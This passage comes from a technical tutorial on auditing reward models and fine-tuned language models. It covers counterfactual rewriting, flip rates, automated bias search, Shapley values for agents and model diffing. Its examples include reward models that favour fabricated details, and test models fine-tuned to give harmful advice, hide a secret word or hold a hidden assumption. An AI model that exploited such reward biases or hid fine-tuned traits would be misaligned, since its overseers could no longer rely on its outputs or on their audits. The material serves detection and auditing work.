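4. Average the differences over the n responses and give a 95% interval, which is the average ± 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences.
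5. Repeat this for the other attributes on the same sample, and sort the attributes by their averages.

Suppose that an explainer tests three attributes on 400 responses and that s is 2 points for each, which gives a margin of about ±0.2 (the numbers are invented):

| Attribute | Average change in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | +0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Agrees with the user | +0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
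| More confident | −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 |

A half-point increase in reward multiplies the odds of being preferred by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Length and agreement both rank above confidence, but the data don't show which of the two ranks higher. If the gap between their effects also varies by 2 points from response to response, the explainer needs about 1,540 responses to measure it to within 0.1 points.

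An average can also hide large effects. If an attribute adds 2 points to half of the responses and subtracts 2 points from the rest, its average effect is zero. *DynaCF* (2026), which aims to make reward models rely less on surface cues, instead records the absolute change in the margin between a preferred and a rejected response, and whether their order flips. Absolute changes cannot cancel out, but an explainer should still compare them with the changes caused by paraphrasing alone.

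### Why correlation is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) show in *RATE* that the difference between the average scores of existing responses with and without an attribute mixes the effect of the attribute with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. They call this comparison the naive method. It takes less work than rewriting the responses, because the explainer only has to label each one as having or lacking the attribute and subtract one group's average from the other's.

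Suppose a reward model deducts 2 points from reviews with typos and ignores sentiment. If 60% of the negative reviews in a dataset contain typos and only 10% of the positive ones do, negative reviews lose 1.2 points on average and positive reviews lose 0.2. The naive method of comparing these averages would wrongly attribute the one-point difference to sentiment. A larger dataset would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

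### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues define the quantity they want as an average treatment effect, a term from medical statistics. Let y(1) be a response with the attribute and y(0) the same response without it, identical in every other way. Then

ATE = average of R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))

where R is the reward model's score. Restricting the average to responses that already have the attribute gives the effect on the treated, and restricting it to responses that lack it gives the effect on the untreated. The two can differ a lot. Someone who wants to know what a policy would gain by starting to flatter users needs the effect on the untreated.

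No dataset contains both y(1) and y(0), so a language model has to write the missing one. It also changes things nobody asked it to change. GPT-4o, the rewriter in these experiments, corrected typos almost every time, whatever the instruction. The error in the score is

ε = R(x, rewrite of y) − R(x, the true counterfactual)

and the explainer cannot measure it, because the true counterfactual is exactly what is missing.

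RATE removes most of this error by rewriting again:

1. Rewrite the response to the opposite value of the attribute.
2. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
3. Score the two rewrites and ignore the score of the original.
4. Subtract the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it, and average over the sample.

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have had their typos corrected. Reber and colleagues illustrate this with an attribute that should not matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that did and left the others clean. Two of the reviews received these scores:

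| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect of the vowel, one rewrite | Effect of the vowel, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, a vowel seems to lower the first review's score by 2 points, but the difference is caused by the review's typos. In the second review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The unwanted "ex" appears in both rewrites, so it also cancels out when they are compared.

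Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The first is that unwanted changes follow the same distribution whether GPT-4o adds the attribute or removes it, so that it is equally likely to fix a typo in either case. The second is that the reward is the sum of two terms, one for the attribute and everything GPT-4o never touches, and one for the things it may change by accident. The second term then has the same expected value for both rewrites, so it cancels out. They present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work.

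Either assumption can fail. The first fails whenever changing the attribute also changes whether the response is true. In one published example, a rewrite for negative sentiment turned a list of what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. This is the largest sentiment effect among the ten HH-RLHF examples that Reber and colleagues print, and it probably reflects correctness. Rewriting twice does not help here, because only the negative version contains the error. The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model penalises typos in formal answers but not in casual ones. An estimate for formality then applies only to responses with as few typos as the rewriter leaves.

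Some attributes do not apply to some responses. When GPT-4o was asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it produced the phrase "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues found such cases by reading samples and recommend revising the rewriting instruction until the samples look right.

### What the experiments with RATE found

Testing an estimator requires a known right answer, which in the vowel experiment is zero. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

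Next they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend little on length. They built a series of datasets of about 9,000 film reviews each, across which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of the effect of length varied greatly between datasets. The one-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the RATE estimate did not change. The drift makes sense because a single rewrite errs in opposite directions for responses with and without the attribute. These errors cancel if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, and stop cancelling as the groups diverge.

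An estimator that always returned zero would pass both tests. A third experiment partly addresses this problem by measuring the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, an open reward model, using 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. The effect should be positive and should not depend on how often helpful responses are also complex. RATE's estimate was positive and nearly constant, while the naive estimate grew with the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knows the true size of the effect, so the experiment shows that RATE's estimate is stable but not whether it is accurate.

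On ordinary data, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared FsfairX, an open reward model, with a model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct FsfairX's biases. RATE's estimates showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive estimates did, and suggested that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

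Reber and colleagues give ArmoRM's scores for every version of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations. Comparing each original with its first rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019 (±0.013). Comparing the two rewrites instead, the longer text scores higher in five cases, and the average difference drops to 0.002 (±0.006). When GPT-4o lengthened one short original, which began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", it also added capitals and punctuation.

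These results do not settle whether reward models favour length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "longer". Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, but in one case it added the fact that solid-state drives are smaller than hard disks. Padding and extra facts both lengthen an answer, and a reward model may score them very differently. Because the rewriting instruction in effect defines the attribute, the published explanation should include it, along with a sample of the rewrites.

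The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Contrastive explanations

Users often ask why one particular answer beat another. Jiang and colleagues explain the result by finding changes that would have reversed it. For each of 15 attributes, they have GPT-4o rewrite the winning response to be worse on that attribute and the losing response to be better. GPT-4o first picks out the words relevant to the attribute and then edits around them, which keeps the rewrite close to the original.

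A rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the order of the two answers, so that a rewritten winner scores below the original loser or a rewritten loser scores above the original winner. It is a semifactual if the order stays the same. In the paper's example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score, but it still wins, so the vague version is a semifactual. A version that encourages cheating loses, so it is a counterfactual. Together, the two rewrites show that the model would still have scored this answer higher than the other if it had been vaguer, but not if it had encouraged cheating.

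All 30 rewrites may fail to flip a given comparison. Jiang and colleagues tried 150 comparisons from each of three datasets. They found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness, and 33% of those from HelpSteer2, where the responses are long and one is clearly better. Two methods that did not use attributes did so in at most 26%, mostly because they rarely improved the losing response enough to make it win.

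To turn these local cases into a global ranking, Jiang and colleagues count how often each attribute's rewrite flips the preference and sort the attributes by this flip rate. They keep separate rankings for rewrites that worsen the preferred response and rewrites that improve the rejected one. They rank attributes for three small open reward models, two with 0.4 billion parameters (v1 and v2) and one with 1.4 billion (pythia), and compare the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of attribute pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

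For worsened winners on the harmlessness data, the attribute rankings for v1 and pythia had a τ of 0.68, so they ordered about 84% of attribute pairs the same way. The ranking for v2 had a τ of only 0.16 with v1 and 0.10 with pythia. v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Only v2 had been trained on this dataset, so the rankings reflected a known difference between the models, which is good evidence that flip rates capture real properties of a model.

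The flip rate has two weaknesses as a measure of influence. It depends on how close the original comparisons were. If vagueness always lowers a response's score by exactly 1 point, making the winner vaguer flips every comparison decided by less than a point and none of the others, so the same model could have different flip rates on different datasets. The flip rate also ignores changes in the unexpected direction. If the winner scores 3 and the loser 1, a rewrite of the winner counts as a semifactual whether it scores 2 or 4, even though a 4 means that an edit meant to make the response worse raised its score.

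Cases where a rewrite changes an answer's score but not which answer the model prefers can be the most interesting. One user asked about betting on dog fights, and v2 rightly preferred the answer that avoided the question. But its score for that answer rose when GPT-4o added disrespectful language or incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found that two reward models with 8 billion parameters also favoured disrespectful rewrites. The flip rate would not show this, so the explainer should also publish the average change in score.

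Because Jiang and colleagues rewrite only once, any tidying by GPT-4o also affects their results. It should make the flip rate too high for improved losers and too low for worsened winners. The ranking may be distorted less than the rates, since the tidying applies to all 15 attributes.

### Training an explainer on the model's reactions

Rewriting a response 15 times for every comparison is slow, and none of the work helps with the next one. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write explanations directly. Given a prompt, two responses and which of them the target reward model scored higher, the language model writes short statements about what the reward model favoured, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

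In the first stage of training, the explainer learns to imitate about 4,800 sets of statements written by GPT-4o. In the second, it writes several candidate statements for each of 4,000 new pairs. A candidate passes the addition test if the lower-scoring response's score rises when a rewriter adds the described behaviour to it. It passes the removal test if the higher-scoring response's score falls when the rewriter takes the behaviour out. Direct Preference Optimization then trains the explainer to prefer statements that passed both tests to those that did not.

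He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 unseen pairs, with three statements for each. With FsfairX as the target, the results were:

| Source of the statements | Passed addition | Passed removal | Passed both | Pointed to the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B explainer, imitation only | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
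| Qwen3-4B explainer, both stages | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

The second stage accounts for all of the improvement over GPT-4o. The gains on two other reward models were smaller. On a Skywork model, the same explainer passed both tests 41.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for GPT-4o. On RM-Mistral-7B, it passed 42.9% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4o. Three training runs on RM-Mistral with different random seeds averaged 43.8%, and the advantage over GPT-4o was statistically significant each time.

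Only 48.4% of the best explainer's statements pass both tests, and the tests are lenient because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If the edits moved the score up or down at random, a statement would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The result is well above that, but a user should still treat each statement as a hypothesis to check.

The explainer was also trained on the same test used to judge it. He and colleagues used new pairs and a different rewriting model for the evaluation, so memorised answers cannot explain the result. But the explainer could have learned to write statements that are easy to apply with a small edit, whether or not they describe what decided the original comparison. The comparison with contrastive explanations is also somewhat unfair, because GPT-4o had to choose three broad attributes from a fixed list, and Jiang and colleagues did not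 design their method to produce statements of this kind.

He and colleagues call the 91.6% figure preference prediction accuracy, but the explainer already knows which response won. A separate language model reads one statement and both responses and chooses the response that the statement fits better. A high score shows that the statement describes a real difference between the responses and fits the winner better, but not that the reward model responds to that difference.

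Some published examples suggest the edits change more than the statement describes. In one, a user asked why cattle can fly, and the statement was that the model rewards answering directly before giving context. The rewriter added "No—cattle cannot fly." to the start of the weaker response, which raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. That response had claimed further down that cattle have wings, so the edit supplied an answer that was correct as well as direct.

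The effects of individual behaviours do not add up to the score gap they are meant to explain. When a prompt asked how many legs a MacBook has, a response that said none scored 6.7 points more than one that said four. Adding the three behaviours the explainer named to the lower-scoring response, one at a time, raised its score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points, a total of 12.8. Removing them from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by 2.3, 0.3 and 0.7 points, a total of 3.3. The behaviours evidently overlap, and their effects can't be treated as separate contributions to the gap on a given input.

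### Attributes nobody thought to list

Reward models have biases that few people would think to test for. Besides length, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence, agreement with the user, answer position, the style of particular models, and redundant whitespace. Methods that need the weights can miss such biases too. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, edits the weights of the scalar head to reduce the influence of attributes on a predefined list.

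Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have language models propose the attributes instead. Their procedure also uses only query access:

1. Collect responses to prompts on one topic from several open models, score them, and ask a language model which attributes are more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. Rewrite responses with and without each attribute, and compute the average change in reward. Also ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which version it prefers.
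3. Keep the attributes that most raise the reward and that the judge most dislikes, have a language model propose variations on them, and repeat.
4. Retest the survivors on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies.

An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the average reward while the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. Among hundreds of candidates, some will pass by luck, since one in twenty attributes that have no real effect passes an ordinary 5% test. Wang and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold in the retest, then checked the remaining candidates again on new prompts.

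They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a major benchmark of reward models at the time. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final check, 10 were confirmed. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about political events and figures. The search that found it began with a single typo in one sampled response. It tested spelling errors, which lowered the average reward by 0.40, then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. A list of attributes like the one Jiang and colleagues used would not have included triple spacing.

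The search found that, when prompts asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an uncited quotation from a named official. The search identified only this instance, but Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested for it by having rewriters add specific, plausible but false details. These additions raised the reward by 2.52 points (±0.51). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to preferring the fabricated version about 93% of the time, whereas the judge preferred it 16% of the time.

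To learn what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and checked whether the first step proposed them. It did so most reliably when a fair share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a fair share did not. The exact rates are uncertain, with only ten runs per condition, but the pattern is expected because a language model can't detect an attribute that appears in none of its examples. Proposing variations helps, as when a typo led to triple spaces. Even so, the search produced candidates for only 7 of 20 topics, and Wang and colleagues think other biases probably remain.

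The ranking also depends on the prompts, just as a ranking of credit-scoring features depends on who applied. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the reward model favoured. On prompts asking for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. Anyone reporting an attribute ranking therefore needs to state what kind of prompts it was measured on.

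RewardExplainer can also search for unlisted attributes, because it writes free-form statements. He et al. grouped its statements about 100 pairs scored by RM-Mistral into 15 general preferences. Some of these conflict, such as answering plainly without digression and adding background beyond the question. The list doesn't show how strong each preference is, so anyone who wants a ranking must still measure each one by rewriting responses.

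To look for biases, He and colleagues kept only statements that passed both the addition and removal tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. This gave six candidate biases for RM-Mistral, including padding, repeating the user's own context, and adding precise-sounding uncertainty ranges. They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of these features. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the discovered biases account for 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained. This is modest but useful evidence that the explanations were right, because it does not rely on the addition and removal tests. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that mitigating a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

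An attribute at the top of a reward model's ranking may not appear in the output of the policy trained against it. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the biases they found involve text very unlike anything the reference model writes. If the policy never produces triple spaces, for example, training cannot reward it for them.

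## Explaining a fine-tuned policy's choices and what fine-tuning changed

A policy may never act on some of the biases in its reward model, so an explainer has to study the policy itself. The explainer must first decide whether to explain why the policy chose an action, how much reward the choice leads to, or how much reward the agent predicts. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) calls these targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Its framework, SVERL, computes separate Shapley values for each target, and a feature's value can be positive for one and negative for another.

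### Three questions about one action

In one of their examples, a self-driving car follows road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so its return (the total reward still to come) is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map, for a return of −1.

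Each target needs its own definition of v(S), the value when only the features in S are known:

- Behaviour: the probability of the action, averaged over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features.
- Outcome: the return that the policy would collect if it chose its action in this state from the known features alone and acted normally everywhere else.
- Prediction: the predicted return, averaged over the same matching states.

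At the first junction, a car that knows neither feature could be at either junction, so it turns right with probability 0.5. Either feature is enough to identify the junction and raise the probability to 1, and the two features share the increase equally. The return is 8 whatever the car knows, so neither feature contributes to the outcome. The predicted return is 8.5 with no features and 8 with either one, so each feature lowers the prediction by 0.25. The same calculation for the second junction completes the table:

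| Contribution of each feature | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

Confusing the targets can lead to a badly wrong explanation. Several groups had tried to explain an agent by applying SHAP software to its value function, which predicts the agent's return. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, who invented SVERL, tested this on noughts and crosses in an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the predicted return is always zero. In one position the agent must block a line or lose. Applying SHAP to the value function gives every square a contribution of zero, while the outcome values are highest for the opponent's two marks. Proximal Policy Optimization also trains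 a value network alongside the policy, and explaining that network's output has the same limitation.

Beechey and colleagues tested SVERL on small games, but it can be adapted to language models by treating parts of the prompt as the features. To explain an outcome, the explainer hides part of the prompt from the policy, lets the policy write a response, and uses the reward model to score that response against the full prompt. The reward model always reads the same prompt, so the arbitrary prompt term in its scores cancels. SVERL hides features for only one action. If that action were a single token, hiding a phrase would change very little, because the policy would see the phrase again when writing the next token. It is therefore better to treat the whole response as one action.

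The behaviour values also depend on how the explainer fills in hidden features. The car in the example follows only the arrow, yet the distance receives half of the credit because it reveals which way the arrow points. If the explainer instead draws the hidden feature independently of the known one, the arrow receives the full 0.5 and the distance receives nothing. This matches what the policy uses, but it requires running the policy on signs that don't exist, such as a right arrow at 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer to fill in hidden features based on the known ones. An explainer who does this should not claim that the policy reads every feature with a non-zero contribution.

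To rank features over many states, an explainer has to average the absolute values of their contributions to behaviour and predictions, because the signed contributions cancel out, as they do on the credit scorecard. Signed contributions to outcomes need not cancel out. In the road-sign example they average 1.25 for each feature, although Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful that average is.

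Beechey and colleagues also warn that Shapley values do not reveal the agent's internal reasoning, and one of their mistakes shows how easily people can read meaning into the numbers. Their 2023 paper interpreted the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates, but they had accidentally swapped the two values. It is better to use an attribution to form a hypothesis and then test it. In the game Minesweeper, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome values, which suggested that these squares made the agent more likely to open them. Beechey and colleagues tested this by computing each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square, which was positive.

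### Approximations and readable substitutes

Calculating SVERL values exactly requires an average over the states for every subset of features, so a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the practical limit. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train two neural networks to estimate the values. The first receives a state with some features hidden and learns to predict what the policy does in the complete state. Many states look identical once features are hidden, so its best prediction is the policy's average output across those states, which is v(S). The second learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. A final correction divides any shortfall equally among the features, so the values sum to the required total even when individual values are inaccurate.

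In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact values fell below 0.01. A typical error could still be almost 0.1, which would be large for a contribution of 0.25. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where training settled after about a million updates for each network. Nobody can compute the exact values for this larger version. A low training error for the second network shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

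Beechey and Şimşek also updated the explanation networks while the policy was still learning. With one or two updates per policy update, the explanations became much less accurate whenever the policy changed quickly, but with 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low. An explanation of a deployed policy can also go out of date when the policy changes, so it should include the version it explains.

Another approach is to replace the policy with a model that people can read. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a trained policy plays 1,000 episodes of a game while the software records every state and the action chosen. The researchers then fit a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to these records. They also compute SHAP values for each state, but use them only to describe the policy and not to fit the substitutes. The table shows each substitute's return as a percentage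 of the original policy's, for policies trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) or with deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that learns the value of each action:

| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
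| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In Lunar Lander, 0 means doing nothing, 1 means firing the left engine and 2 means firing the main engine, so for a state halfway between doing nothing and firing the main engine, the regression predicts firing the left engine.

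Qian and colleagues mainly measure success by return, which is a poor measure of faithfulness. On Lunar Lander with DQN, logistic regression got almost twice the return of the policy it was meant to explain, but it chose the same action as the policy in 73.0% of states, compared with 78.0% for the tree. The published tree diagrams stop at three levels so that people can read them, but the scores are for the full trees, which nobody has shown to be readable.

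A readable substitute also needs readable features. The first split in the Ms. Pac-Man tree for PPO tests whether feature 13 is above 0.81. Feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what it means. The Lunar Lander features are physical quantities, and vertical speed has the largest SHAP values under all three training algorithms the researchers tried, which makes sense for a landing.

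Qian and colleagues leave language models to future work. Road Runner has 18 actions, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a small tree is unlikely to reproduce the model's choices. The tree could more plausibly predict a single decision, such as whether the policy refuses a request, from features of the prompt that people can name. The explainer would then report how often the tree and the policy agree on new prompts.

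### Why this token and not that one

With so many tokens to choose from, the question "why this token?" is vague until the explainer names an alternative. Contrastive attribution explains why a policy gave token a a higher probability than token b. A language model computes a number z for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking exp(z) and dividing by the sum over all tokens. That sum is the same for a and b, so

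log p(a) − log p(b) = z_a − z_b

and all other tokens drop out. The explainer can then apply Shapley values, LIME or gradients to this difference.

Consider the prompt "My sister is a surgeon. Yesterday", which the policy continues with "she". The explainer replaces one part of the prompt at a time (the probabilities are invented):

| Prompt | p(she) | p(he) | log p(she) | log p(she) − log p(he) |
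|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.92 | 3.00 |
| "cousin" for "sister" | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |
| "In hospitals" for "Yesterday" | 0.04 | 0.002 | −3.22 | 3.00 |

Replacing "Yesterday" lowers the log-probability of "she" by 2.30, compared with 0.69 for "sister", so "Yesterday" matters most if we consider only the probability of "she". But "Yesterday" only makes a pronoun likely. Most people would want to know why the policy chose "she" rather than "he", and comparing those two words attributes the full 3.00 to "sister" and nothing to "Yesterday". Comparing "she" with "the" would give a different answer, so the explanation has to state which alternative it uses.

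To explain a refusal, the explainer could compare the whole refusal with a whole helpful answer, by subtracting the log-probability of one from that of the other. This is safer than comparing only their first tokens, which fails if both responses start with "I", as in "I can't" and "I'd be happy to". Comparing whole responses requires access to token probabilities, and an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may omit one that the explainer needs.

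### Where fine-tuning changed a response

The same subtraction works between two models. To see what fine-tuning changed, the explainer gives the policy π and the reference model π_ref the same prompt and response and compares their probabilities. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it, so the logarithm of the ratio splits exactly into one term per token:

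log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = sum over t of log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Take a response of three tokens:

| Token | Reference model | Fine-tuned policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| , | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| definitely | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| Whole response | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.69 |

Fine-tuning made a yes more likely and emphasis on it less likely, and together these changes halved the probability of the response. The log-ratio takes one pass through each model and, unlike Shapley values for parts of a response, needs no baseline, deleted text or sampling. The two models must tokenize text the same way, as they normally do when one is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

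For some policies the log-ratio is also a reward. If a policy is the exact solution to the fine-tuning problem with the KL penalty, and Z(x) is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one, then

r(x, y) = τ × log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + τ × log Z(x)

Direct Preference Optimization puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's score. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels and training never has to compute it. A policy trained this way therefore contains an implicit reward model, which scores a response as τ times the log-ratio, up to the prompt term. At τ = 0.1, the three tokens above contribute +0.069, 0 and −0.139.

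For a policy trained against a separate reward model, the equation holds only if training has reached the exact solution. An explainer can test this by comparing the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt with τ times the difference in their log-ratios. A large mismatch means the reward model does not account for some of the policy's behaviour.

Even at the exact solution, a token's log-ratio is not the reward for that word. It measures how much the token improved the prospects for the rest of the response:

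π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) = average of exp(r/τ) over the reference model's completions after the token / the same average before it

Suppose the reference model starts its answers with "Sure" or "Sorry" equally often, every answer starting with "Sorry" scores 1, every other answer scores 0, and τ = 1. The average of exp(r) is (e + 1)/2 = 1.86 before the first token and e = 2.72 after "Sorry". The log-ratio is log(2.72/1.86) = 0.38 for "Sorry" and −0.62 for "Sure", and the gap between them equals the one-point difference in reward. Every later token has a log-ratio of zero because the first word determines the score. An explainer who looked only at the reasons given in the refusal would therefore find no effect of fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning made the whole refusal more likely.

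The log-ratio thus shows where the policy changed but not why. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so "definitely" may have become less likely only because training made "probably" more likely. The log-ratio also does not show which part of the prompt triggered the change or which training examples produced it. To find how much each part of the prompt contributed, the explainer computes Shapley values for the parts in both models, using the log-probability of "definitely" as the output, and subtracts the reference model's values from the policy's. By the linearity axiom, the differences are the Shapley values of the log-ratio. If the phrase "I'm a nurse" contributes +0.2 in the reference model and −0.9 in the policy, it accounts for −1.1 of the change.

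### Ranking the changes over many prompts

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models. The log-ratio of the fine-tuned policy's probabilities to the reference model's, averaged over responses that the policy writes, equals the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. An explainer can use the log-ratio to find the tokens on which the two models disagree most and sort them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* and found mostly low-level formatting patterns. Their main experiments instead compare whole responses, which requires only submitting prompts and reading the output.

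One of the two methods they compare uses language models throughout:

1. Collect one response from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a language model list the differences between the two responses to each prompt.
3. Group similar differences, and have a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers".
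4. Discard any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.
5. Test the surviving hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model reads both responses in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis names, and decides which response shows the behaviour more strongly, or that the hypothesis does not separate them.

The test measures frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the responses. Accuracy is the share of those picks that match the hypothesis, so guessing gives 50%. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. These are very different findings, so an explanation should give both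 numbers.

Ranking hypotheses by frequency can put a dangerous change far below a change in answer length. Kempf and colleagues tested a case with a known answer by comparing an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. The hypothesis that it gives shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. The copy's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. The 100% accuracy is based on only 17 prompts, so the true accuracy could be about 80%.

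Kempf and colleagues then compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are secret, with a preview from September 2025. Their method showed that the preview's responses used more tables and headings, while the stable version's were more conversational and narrative. They checked two of the differences by counting. The share of responses with Markdown tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with LaTeX mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had given the hypothesis about tables a frequency of 11.4%, close to the direct count. Google had not documented these changes, so outsiders can use the method to learn something new about a model with secret weights. But the comparison can't show whether Google changed the weights, the instructions given to the model or something else.

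The second method feeds both models' responses to a third, open model and uses a sparse autoencoder to break that model's activations into features. Features that are active more often for one model's responses become the hypotheses. This method also works without access to the models under study. The two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's were more literal. For example, it found that the Gemini preview used more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up a Markdown table.

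In one experiment, researchers trained a copy of another open model, Gemma 2 9B, to assume that its user is a woman, and both methods missed this assumption. They detected only shorter answers and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the prompts gave the assumption a chance to show, and that it rarely appeared even on those. More prompts of the same kind would help only slowly. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a single example is not enough to form a group. An explainer who suspects a particular behaviour should therefore write prompts that invite it.

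### What activations add

A hidden trait may be easier to find inside the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. The method feeds 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, to a model before and after fine-tuning, and records the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens. It then subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the differences over all samples.

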